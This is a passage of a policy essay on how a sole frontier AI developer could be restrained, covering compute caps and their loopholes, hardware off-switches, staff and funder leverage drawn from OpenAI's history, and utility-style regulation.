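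A cap on computing power might also lead to fewer algorithmic advances. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, found that the largest advances had historically needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives an imaginary case in which a new method doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ operations and multiplies it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. A developer limited to small experiments might never notice the larger gain.

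The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The transformer experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper's estimates for 10²³ are extrapolations. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A cap would probably slow efficiency gains, but it would not stop them.

A cap on each run also allows many experiments. A site with 100,000 H100s, running at half its top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. It could do about 3,000 such runs a year, each within the cap.

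### Leaks outside the main training run

Developers can improve a model after its main training by giving it further practice, better tools or ways to reason step by step. Epoch AI's review cites estimates that one such improvement often helps as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute. MIRI's separate limit on further training would restrict some of these improvements, but fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent of the original training compute, and adding better tools may require no training at all.

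A developer can also use a large model to teach a small one, a technique called *distillation*. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities for about 3 percent of the training compute. Ansari describes a loophole in which a developer trains a teacher above a legal threshold, never releases it, and sells a distilled version that falls below the threshold. A strict cap would ban that teacher, but a sole developer would already own powerful models from before the cap and could use those as teachers unless the rules counted the teachers' compute too.

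A developer can also use more compute to run a model than to train it. A model often does better if it works on a problem for longer, and a developer can run many copies at once. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. A cap on training would not limit any of this. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous.

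A developer can also spread training across small sites. Eight clusters of sixteen H100s, costing about $4 million at 2025 prices, could together perform 10²⁴ operations in three months if they lost no time exchanging data, though in practice they would lose a good deal. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, and the computers in one project exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. MIRI's rules would ban linking clusters in this way, but inspectors would have to find the links to enforce the ban.

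AI that improves algorithms could become the fastest-growing way around the cap. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI, which suggests that this has begun. If AI doubled the pace of efficiency gains, a factor of 3 a year would become 9, and after two years a fixed cap would permit 81 times as much effective compute. The AI doing this research would not need a training run above the cap.

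### Lowering the cap

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) would give an international agency the power to lower the cap as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the agency would have to cut a cap of 10²⁴ operations to about 10²³ after two years to hold effective compute constant. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the cap would have to fall to 10²², which sixteen H100s can perform in a week.

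The limit on unmonitored hardware would have to fall as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if training efficiency triples each year, a training run that once needed 10,000 H100s would need only about 1,000 two years later. MIRI's limit of sixteen chips would then have to drop below two over the same period. Inspections would start with data centres, then extend to university laboratories and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring home computers is possible and consider it morally undesirable anyway.

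A falling cap could be harder to repeal if the law fixed the schedule in advance. The developer would then need someone to act to stop the cap from tightening, whereas under a fixed cap it benefits whenever the regulator does nothing. But the schedule could easily be wrong, because estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2 to 50 times a year. The cap might fall so fast that it blocks harmless work, or far too slowly to offset better algorithms.

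### Limiting research and chips

MIRI proposes restricting the research itself, which Scher and colleagues admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments could interview those people about their work, encourage whistleblowers and have inspectors read the code of medium-sized training runs. Scientists would lose the freedom to publish some results, and the public would lose methods that make useful AI cheaper. Interviews would achieve less once AI systems did much of the research.

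Limiting the total number of chips would do more, because it would constrain experiments and everyday use as well as training. Scher and colleagues think that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still prefer to keep the chips under supervision, because dismantling them would also remove the AI services people already use.

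One compromise is to slow the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections than answering users' questions did, so a site with slow connections could serve customers but would train models poorly. The difference is shrinking as methods for training across scattered sites improve. Ansari cites research that cut the connection speed needed for large-scale training by a factor of 100.

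### One developer, a few sites

A sole developer would make some of this easier. It would probably have a few large, well-known sites. If the law allowed nobody else to run a large cluster, inspectors could treat any other large cluster as a breach without working out what it was for. Most of the relevant researchers would also have the same employer, so inspectors would have fewer places to look for banned work.

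A falling cap would be harder to set, though, because the table's efficiency estimates come largely from comparing models by many developers. A sole developer would also have reason to understate its progress, because an accurate figure would lower its cap.

Counting chips would reveal a breach but not prevent one. A developer that owned its chips, generated its own electricity and controlled all the passwords could exceed the cap even with inspectors present. To stop it, someone else would have to control at least one of the three.

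A public body could own the chips and lease them to the developer, but the developer's staff would still operate them, so the owner would need its own people on site. A grid operator could cut the power if the site had no generators, but that would harm the developer's customers as much as revoking its licence would. Foreign chip makers could refuse to sell replacements. AI chips typically last only a few years, so the developer would eventually lose computing power, but it could finish many training runs first.

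If the developer were a state project, its government could seize the chips and take over the power grid. Only controls held abroad or built into the hardware would be outside its reach.

### Keys and off-switches

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes chips that stop working unless someone outside keeps renewing their permission. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits:

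1. A circuit generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip.
2. The authoriser signs that number with a secret key, which turns it into a licence.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its stored allowance of operations.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the circuit blocks a function that the chip needs.

Each licence must match a new random number, so the developer could not reuse an old one. Petrie chose expiring licences over a "stop" signal because an owner could block any signal by disconnecting and shielding the chips. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100.

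Another advantage of expiring licences is that the chips would stop if the authoriser did nothing, whereas an ordinary regulator that fails to act lets the developer continue. This advantage would be smaller if renewal became a routine that nobody dared to interrupt.

Several parties could share the key. If five held parts of it and any three could renew a licence, the developer would have to persuade three of them, and the chips would stop only if three refused. If all five had to agree, any one of them could stop a dangerous training run, but a hostile or careless member could also shut down all the chips' other work. The developer might buy off the key holders, as it might the third party in Schelling's bet.

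A more selective licence would let the key holders refuse a training run while customers continued to use existing models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an extra processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that could require a licence only for computations above a set size. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds an enclosure that permanently disables the chip if someone tampers with it.

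*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using such controls to build a worldwide "Compute Pause Button". States could also hold keys to each other's chips, which Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers more favourable than ordinary treaties. Finke nevertheless assumes that no such keys will be available. States would then keep to an agreement mainly to protect their reputations, and North and Weingast found that this concern had seldom made kings keep their commitments.

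### How ready is the hardware?

No one has built a working version of these controls. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 if researchers made a concerted effort. In April 2026 Ansari still rated off-switches plausible but lacking working prototypes. Ansari rated shared control of training runs "speculative", the lowest of four grades, partly because nobody had settled who would hold the keys or what would happen if one holder failed to respond.

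Chips such as the H100 already have some useful features, including built-in keys and a way to prove which software they are running. NVIDIA designed these to protect cloud customers from each other, so they offer little protection against an owner willing to open up the chip. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion. A sole developer would have more money, excellent engineers and perhaps the best AI for finding flaws. If it designed its own chips, it might also be able to hide a way around the lock. To guard against this, Petrie proposes that auditors check the design and take apart a sample of the finished chips.

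The lock may not have to prevent all tampering. Ansari argues that it only needs to ensure that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals and cameras. That standard suits a sole developer with a few sites, as long as someone can still punish the developer after inspectors report a violation.

Estimates in Ansari's survey range from 18 months to 4 years for developing the new chips, plus another 4 years for them to become widespread. If efficiency tripled each year, a cap fixed today would permit 420 to 6,600 times as much effective compute after those 5.5 to 8 years (3^5.5 to 3^8). The wait could be shorter with a sole developer, because a government could require one buyer to replace its chips much sooner than a whole industry would.

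Until then, inspectors would have to rely on cameras, power meters and their own presence on site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests using a device that both sides trust to record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could later check the developer's account of its work against that record. This would suit a few large sites and need no new AI chips. However, it is only an outline so far, and recording traffic would not stop a training run.

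### The closing window

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*, published in August, that if a government waits to impose a cap until the danger is obvious, it could be too late. Barnett also works at MIRI and uses the institute's proposal as the model of what a government would need to be able to do. The paper describes fifteen ways a government could lose that ability and grades how easily it could recover from each.

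Some developments that would weaken a cap would be fairly easy to reverse, such as a state's refusal to accept inspectors. Finding chips after they had spread to many small owners would be difficult. Barnett considers it almost impossible to undo progress in algorithms or the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. A developer might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train such a model but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

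Barnett's definition of the point of no return includes models that can substantially help to build a dangerous successor, even if the models themselves are harmless. By that definition, the point of no return may be close, as Anthropic's November filing about its own threshold suggests. If a sole developer already had such a model, a cap on training would come too late to contain it, and inspectors would also have to monitor how the developer used its chips.

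The paper recommends that governments start tracking chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, pay for research on monitoring and require developers to report what their models can do. These steps would cost little compared with a halt, and they would also help a government that only wanted to slow a developer down. Barnett admits that nobody can say where the points of no return are. This is a good reason to prepare early, but it also makes it hard to test the claim that there is still time to act.

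Several of Barnett's grades would change if there were only one developer. Chips at a few sites would be easier to track than chips spread across an industry. Barnett puts the political influence of AI companies among the reversible problems, which is plausible while there are several companies and a government can switch suppliers. With a sole developer, that influence looks harder to reverse, because a government that depended on it for AI would find it much harder to resist its lobbying against a cap.

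## Can staff or funders hold it back?

A sole developer would need staff and money to build its models, so its staff or funders could in principle hold it back by walking away. Both groups threatened to do so at OpenAI in November 2023, but they were trying to overrule the board, whose job was to keep the company to its mission.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a business. On Friday, November 17, four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that the independent directors held no equity. The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president,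 as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

McCauley later testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The structure let the directors dismiss Altman but did little to help them afterwards. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's reporting, executives said they would quit unless the board explained itself or resigned within 30 minutes. Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

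On Sunday the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed too. Some investors were exploring legal action.

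The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* puts the planned sale at up to $1 billion, which would average $1.3 million per employee, though some held far more than others. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was still preparing to buy, but on the assumption that he would return.

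On Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, D'Angelo kept his, and the share sale went ahead.

### Money, loyalty or a bad explanation

If the staff revolted over money, a board that enforced a capability limit should expect the same reaction, because a limit could lower the value of the staff's shares as much as losing a chief executive. Shontell also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. But money does not explain everyone's behaviour. Sutskever estimated in 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026), so he had more to lose than almost anyone, yet he voted to dismiss Altman. He testified that he signed the letter to try to save the company from destruction (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026).

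OpenAI has emphasised loyalty. Anna Makanju, one of its vice presidents, said Altman returned because employees believed it was the "right thing" (Fortune, 2024). Toner has said that many of them feared retaliation if they did not support him, and thought the company would end if he did not return. Changing how staff are paid would do little about either loyalty or fear. The directors would need to know the staff and have their trust before a crisis began. Loyalty could also help maintain a limit, but only while the chief executive supported it.

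In their letter, the employees complained mostly about the process. They told the directors, "you have never provided any written evidence", according to the text reproduced in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023). They also accused the board of saying that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for the new board. In a summary of the findings, OpenAI faulted the old directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry or any warning to key stakeholders.

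This is the easiest of the three problems to fix. A board could agree with staff in advance on what counts as a breach, and publish the evidence if one occurred. "He trained a model above the limit on March 3" is easier to defend than "we no longer trust him". The board might still struggle if the evidence concerned a secret model it could not safely describe.

All three motives are plausible, and they probably reinforced one another. Whatever the motive, Microsoft's offer made the threat believable because employees who resigned could get similar jobs almost immediately.

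WilmerHale found that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had told staff much the same in a memo at the time (Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, 2023), and Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors (Fortune, 2024). Because the board was not trying to slow OpenAI down, the episode is weak evidence about how staff would react to a capability limit. It is better evidence that a board's legal powers are not enough if nearly everyone it oversees opposes it. The OpenAI Foundation now has clearer legal powers, but Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees little chance of another such dismissal and thinks the new directors are pressing harder for investor returns.

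### What bonuses do to caution

Pay can work against restraint even when nobody is rebelling. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) explains why employers often pay a flat salary even when they can measure part of what a worker produces.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and divides them between p hours on making a model more capable and c hours on checking that it is safe. Both kinds of work are equally tiring. The employer can measure capability but not care, so it pays

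salary + b × p,

where b is the bonus for an hour's worth of measured progress. If b is zero, the researcher has no financial reason to prefer either task and may as well divide the time as the employer asks. If b is even slightly above zero, every hour moved from checking to capability raises the researcher's pay, so all 40 hours go to capability.

If the project's value is p × c, an even split gives 20 × 20 = 400 and the bonus gives 40 × 0 = 0, so the employer does better by paying no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom proved a general version of this result for work in which the unmeasured task is essential. They also showed that if an employer can measure one task well and the other only poorly, it should usually weaken the reward for the well-measured task too.

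AI companies can easily measure benchmark scores, release dates and sales. Careful work is harder to measure because often its only visible result is that an accident didn't happen. A bonus for the number of safety tests completed would mostly encourage people to run quick, easy tests. Many AI researchers care about safety for its own sake, so a small bonus for easily measured results would not make them abandon it, as the researcher in the example does, but it would still encourage them to put less effort into it.

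Unlike bonuses, shares give a typical engineer little reason to rush a particular test, because one engineer among OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees can hardly affect the company's value. But shares give the whole workforce a common interest in growth, which matters when a board or regulator wants to restrain the company. Senior executives share that interest and also have a reason to rush tests, because their decisions can move the share price.

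### Paying people to wait

The simplest alternative is to pay good salaries and no equity. A company with rivals would lose people by doing this, though perhaps not all of them. ABC7 News reports that Sutskever turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, then a nonprofit. A sole developer could drop equity more easily because no other frontier developer would be offering any. Its staff might still want to push capabilities out of curiosity or for promotion, as the scientists at Los Alamos did.

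A developer could also defer part of everyone's pay until it had shown that its models were safe. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators similarly required banks to hold back much of senior bankers' bonuses for years and to reclaim some if problems emerged. In Williamson's terms, the deferred pay is a hostage. Suppose an engineer is owed $500,000 in five years and will lose it if auditors find that the engineer helped to break the limit. With a 30 percent chance of detection, the expected loss is $150,000, which would outweigh a promotion worth $100,000. With a 10 percent chance, the expected loss is only $50,000, less than the promotion is worth.

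The details could easily defeat the purpose. If staff receive the money when a safety case succeeds, those writing it have a reason to make it look better than it is. It would be safer to pay after a fixed period unless an outside auditor had found a breach. The deferred amount should be cash, because deferred shares would add to the staff's interest in growth. Staff should keep what they are owed if they resign or report a problem, because otherwise the scheme would make objecting cost them money.

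### The right to refuse

Employees who cannot stop a training run may still be able to refuse to work on it. American workplace law protects people who refuse a task mainly when it puts them in immediate danger of death or serious injury, so an engineer who fears that a model will endanger the public would rarely qualify. A developer could write a broader right into its employment contracts, forbidding managers from punishing anyone who refused to help exceed the limit.

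The right to refuse a task would achieve little if managers could give the task to someone else. Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos did not noticeably slow the Manhattan Project. Refusal has more effect when a particular person's consent is required, as when an airline captain declines to take off. A developer could require several named engineers to approve any large training run and set up the compute cluster so that it can't start the run without their approval. Managers would then look for agreeable engineers, so someone outside the company would have to help choose them.

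### Penalties for speaking

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left the month before, refused to sign even though he believed it would cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision, had not known about it, and had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Journalists then found his signature on company documents that contained such terms, and critics accused him of lying. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. A company can use a contract like this to keep a breach secret without threatening to fire anyone, and the penalty grows with the company's value.

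Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's safety research until it fired him that spring, said the company had warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security. By his account, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the company later told him that the memo was why it had fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI accused him of leaking information and disputed his version.

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of frontier companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They argued that much of what worried them was legal, so they were poorly served by ordinary whistleblower laws, which mostly protect people who report crimes. They wanted companies to allow anonymous reports to boards, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate public warnings if those channels failed. OpenAI replied that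 it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" (Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators asked the company who received the reports made through its channels.

The same gap would affect a capability limit. If the limit were only a company policy, exceeding it would be legal, so an employee who reported the breach might have little protection. If the limit were set by statute, ordinary whistleblower laws would cover those reports.

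Protection has improved since then. California's SB 53 forbids large frontier developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the act, to the authorities or within the company. Developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But this special protection covers only staff who work on those risks, and the first people to notice a secret training run might be electricians or network engineers.

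Anthropic goes further in some respects. Its scaling policy lets staff send reports to more than one person, anonymously if they wish, and its board receives a summary every quarter. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These rules are sensible, but the company can amend them like the rest of the policy.

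### The October dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff in October 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether such protections work. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not say what any of them had done.

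The three gave their own accounts:

- Korbak, who was the technical contact for METR's audit of the break-in, said OpenAI had told him, without putting it in writing, that it objected to how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said it had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
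- Balesni believed the company had dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI", and their joint letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

The letter also denied that the fired researchers had leaked a story about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor. It warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak and might give OpenAI an excuse to end its work with METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

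Either side could be right, since a company can have a legitimate reason to punish someone for breaching confidentiality, even if that person also raised safety concerns. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so the fear about METR has not come true so far. But colleagues deciding whether to report something had to guess from the same incomplete evidence as everyone else. An independent tribunal that could read the files and publish its reasons would help honest employees, and would also help the company if its account was true.

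A developer can also remove internal critics without accusing them of anything. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that the company dissolved her team in 2024. The Mendocino Voice reports that OpenAI let the team's members look for other jobs at the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue her work, so she left.

### A statement without a threat

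Staff have also tried to influence the whole industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" that research. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

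The statement is good evidence that many insiders want someone to be able to slow AI down, but weaker evidence that they would do it themselves. It contained no request for any company to stop, and nobody who signed it promised to resign or refuse work. The signatories came from several companies, yet numbered only about a quarter of OpenAI's headcount. In November 2023, by contrast, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave within days.

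The signatories said that competition kept any one company from slowing down alone. That explanation would not apply to a sole developer, so its staff might be more willing to demand restraint. But they might also be less worried if they thought a developer without rivals would already be careful.

### When there is nowhere else to go

During the 2023 crisis, OpenAI's rivals were "crawling all over" its staff, an investor told The Irish Times, and Salesforce's chief executive offered to match their salaries. Employees of a sole developer would have no comparable offers. Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year and could earn $900,000 at a rival or $300,000 outside frontier AI. Resigning would cost the researcher $100,000 a year while rivals exist. Once they are gone, it would cost $700,000 a year and mean giving up frontier AI work.

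Without other employers to go to, staff would find it harder to force out a board that wanted restraint, as OpenAI's staff did. They would also find it harder to resist managers who wanted to push capabilities. Which effect matters more depends on who controls the developer and what they want.

A sole developer would also find it harder to replace its staff, because it could not recruit experienced people from rivals. If a few hundred key researchers resigned together, they might stop its work for months. But they would have to trust one another to go through with it, and managers could try to buy off the leaders. A mass resignation would also slow the company less as AI took over more of the research, and much less once models could do nearly all of it, which is when restraint might matter most.

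Resigning can still draw public attention. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that industry leaders called for slower development in September 2026 after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning. A state project could make even that difficult by classifying its work. When Rotblat left Los Alamos, he agreed not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues and told them he was worried about his wife in Poland.

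### Who supplies the money

A funder can hold a developer back only if it can withhold money the developer needs, and it will want to do so only if it doesn't gain too much from growth. Few sources of funding meet both conditions.

| Source of money | Who gains from growth | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' equity | Shareholders, often including staff | Investors, but only by refusing new money |
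| Equity with capped returns | Investors up to the cap, then whoever receives the excess | The same investors |
| Philanthropic endowment | Nobody in particular, unless it holds the developer's shares | Donors before they give, trustees afterwards |
| Customers' revenue | The developer and its owners | Customers who can manage without the product |
| Annual public appropriation | Agencies that use the AI and places that host the work | The legislature, every year |

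Investors have power over a company that loses money, as OpenAI did in 2025, because it has to keep raising money from them. But they usually invest because they expect growth, so they are more likely to withhold money from a developer that slows down than from one that speeds up. Customers also provide money, but most customers of a sole developer would have no good alternative.

An endowment can remove the pressure to grow, but few donors could afford to fund frontier AI. OpenAI received only about $130 million in donations in its early years and restructured in 2019 to raise capital. Its foundation now holds about $200 billion in OpenAI shares. If a capability limit cut the company's value by 10 percent, the foundation would lose $20 billion it could have spent on charitable work. The foundation could sell most of its shares and invest elsewhere without giving up its power to appoint directors.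 At a payout of 5 percent, $200 billion would provide $10 billion a year, or about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue in 2026.

Annual appropriations give a legislature the clearest power to stop a project. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion and digging some 14 miles of tunnel. This power may be weaker over a project that, unlike the collider, is expected to help win a war. In the Manhattan Project, fear of an investigation into the spending was a reason to carry on. Legislators could also lose their leverage if the project earned money by selling its AI, or if an agency came to depend on that income.

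### What became of OpenAI's cap

OpenAI once tried to limit its investors' gains. When it created a business arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its nonprofit. Later investors had lower caps.

A cap on investors' returns can change what they want the developer to do, but only if it is low enough. Suppose an investor's shares will be worth 5 times the original investment if the developer keeps to its limit. If it pushes ahead, the shares have an even chance of being worth 12 times the investment or nothing, an average of 6. An investor who wants the highest average return would prefer that the developer push ahead. If returns are capped at 8 times the investment, the average from pushing ahead falls to 4 and the investor prefers restraint. A cap of 100 times would have no effect, because the shares would never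 be worth that much in either case.

But someone has to receive the excess. In the example, the nonprofit would receive the last 4 of the 12 if the gamble paid off and nothing if the developer held back. OpenAI's cap therefore gave the nonprofit, which was responsible for restraint, its own reason to want extraordinary growth. A better design would pay the excess to someone with no influence over the developer.

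OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, and its investors now hold ordinary shares. More than 30 people, including nine former employees, had urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in an earlier version of the plan, which they said would remove important safeguards (Fortune). In May 2025, Altman told staff that the cap made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many. By that reasoning, a sole developer should have a cap. A cap would also be easier to impose on a sole developer, since investors who disliked it could not invest in a rival frontier developer.

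### Listings and long contracts

In May 2026, CBS News reported that OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not do so in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic still planned to list its shares at that point, and by November it was reporting to US securities regulators.

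A stock market listing would probably make restraint harder. The share price would show within minutes how much investors disliked a pause, and staff would see the effect on their own wealth. But a listing would help with detection, since a listed company must tell shareholders about important developments and can be sued for misleading them. Anthropic's November filing about its research threshold is an example.

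Long-term contracts for computing power may be a greater obstacle. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy $300 billion of capacity from Oracle over about five years and another $250 billion from Microsoft. Altman put OpenAI's total commitments that November at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Anthropic agreed the same month to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft. The companies may have revised some of these terms since. The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's entire 2026 revenue of about $50 billion.

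Suppose a developer earns $50 billion this year, expects to earn $100 billion next year with a better model, and has agreed to pay $60 billion for compute. If the better model succeeds, the developer will have $40 billion left for everything else. If it stops at its present model and its revenue stays the same, it will be $10 billion short before paying any salaries. A developer that rented compute by the month could rent less.

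The contract also makes the next training run look cheap, because the developer has to pay for the chips whether or not it uses them and saves almost nothing by leaving them idle. Its suppliers may have borrowed heavily to build the data centres, which would give them their own reason to oppose a capability limit. A contract could suspend payments if the developer reached a legal limit, though the supplier would charge more for taking that risk. The government that set the limit could cover part of the cost.

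### Room to wait

Money can also make restraint easier. A developer that needs new investment every year has to keep impressing investors. One with millions of subscribers and no rivals could earn a steady income from its existing models, so it could spend two years on a safety problem and still pay its staff. Reliable tax revenue similarly helped English kings keep their promises to lenders. Anthropic could afford to announce a delay in November even though it had rivals.

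This argument is persuasive about financial pressure, and it suggests that a sole developer should have little debt, few fixed commitments and a reliable income before a limit takes effect. But a developer in that position could also afford to push capabilities, and no investor or legislature could stop it by withholding money.

The way customers pay could reduce that danger. A government could buy access to the developer's existing models for a fixed annual fee, high enough to cover its costs, and stop paying if auditors found a breach. The developer would then have a secure income that did not rise with capability. The government would have to be willing to do without the AI, or at least to run the existing models itself while the developer went unpaid. Regulators have long made a similar bargain with electricity and telephone companies, whose returns they set.

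## What do regulated utilities show?

In most of the United States, the state gives one private company a monopoly on delivering electricity in each area. In return, the company must serve everyone and let a public commission set its prices. According to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025), private companies deliver about 70 percent of the country's electricity and 95 percent of its gas on these terms. The commission also reviews the company's spending and can refuse to let it charge customers for facilities they did not need. Governments have sometimes gone further and forbidden a monopoly to enter other businesses.

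A government that gave one company an exclusive licence to train frontier AI could demand similar concessions. Each would change the company's reasons for building more, though none would limit capability directly.

### Profits that grow with plant

Commissions traditionally set prices so that a company recovers its running costs and earns a fair return on its plant. They can't know exactly what return investors require. If they set it too low, the company can't raise money, so they tend to err on the high side.

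Suppose capital costs a developer 8 percent a year and the regulator allows a return of 10 percent. Each extra $1 billion of data centres then brings in $100 million a year and costs $80 million, so the developer gains $20 million a year even if nobody needs the buildings. In *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, Averch and Johnson (1962) showed that a company allowed to earn more on capital than it pays for it will use more capital than the cheapest way of producing its output requires. They applied the idea to American telephone and telegraph companies, and added that such a company might expand into other regulated markets even at a loss.

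The derivation takes two lines. Let K be the value of the plant, L the amount of labour, w the wage, r the cost of capital and s the allowed return. The regulator requires that

(revenue − wL)/K ≤ s.

The company's profit is revenue − wL − rK. If it earns the most the regulator allows, revenue − wL equals sK, so its profit is (s − r)K. It can then earn more only by owning more plant.

*The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of lecture notes, explains why a regulator can't solve this by bringing s close to r. The company still has to collect its return from customers, who will pay only so much. For example, suppose a developer with K billion dollars of data centres could earn at most 0.2K − 0.002K² billion dollars a year above its cost of capital.

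| Allowed return (capital costs 8 percent) | Data centres the developer builds | Yearly profit above the cost of capital |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| 10 percent | $90 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 9 percent | $95 billion | $0.95 billion |

The stricter limit reduces profit but leads to slightly more building, because the developer must spread its earnings over more plant to stay within it. If the limit were exactly 8 percent, the developer would earn nothing extra whatever it built, so it would have no financial reason to prefer any particular size.

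Data centres could make this incentive more persistent than it is for electricity companies, because AI chips last only a few years while power lines last for decades. If the regulator wrote off $100 billion of equipment over five years, the developer would have to spend $20 billion a year to maintain the asset base on which its profits are calculated, and each round of spending would buy faster chips. A commission could counter this by refusing any return on equipment beyond a compute cap.

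### How much do utilities overbuild?

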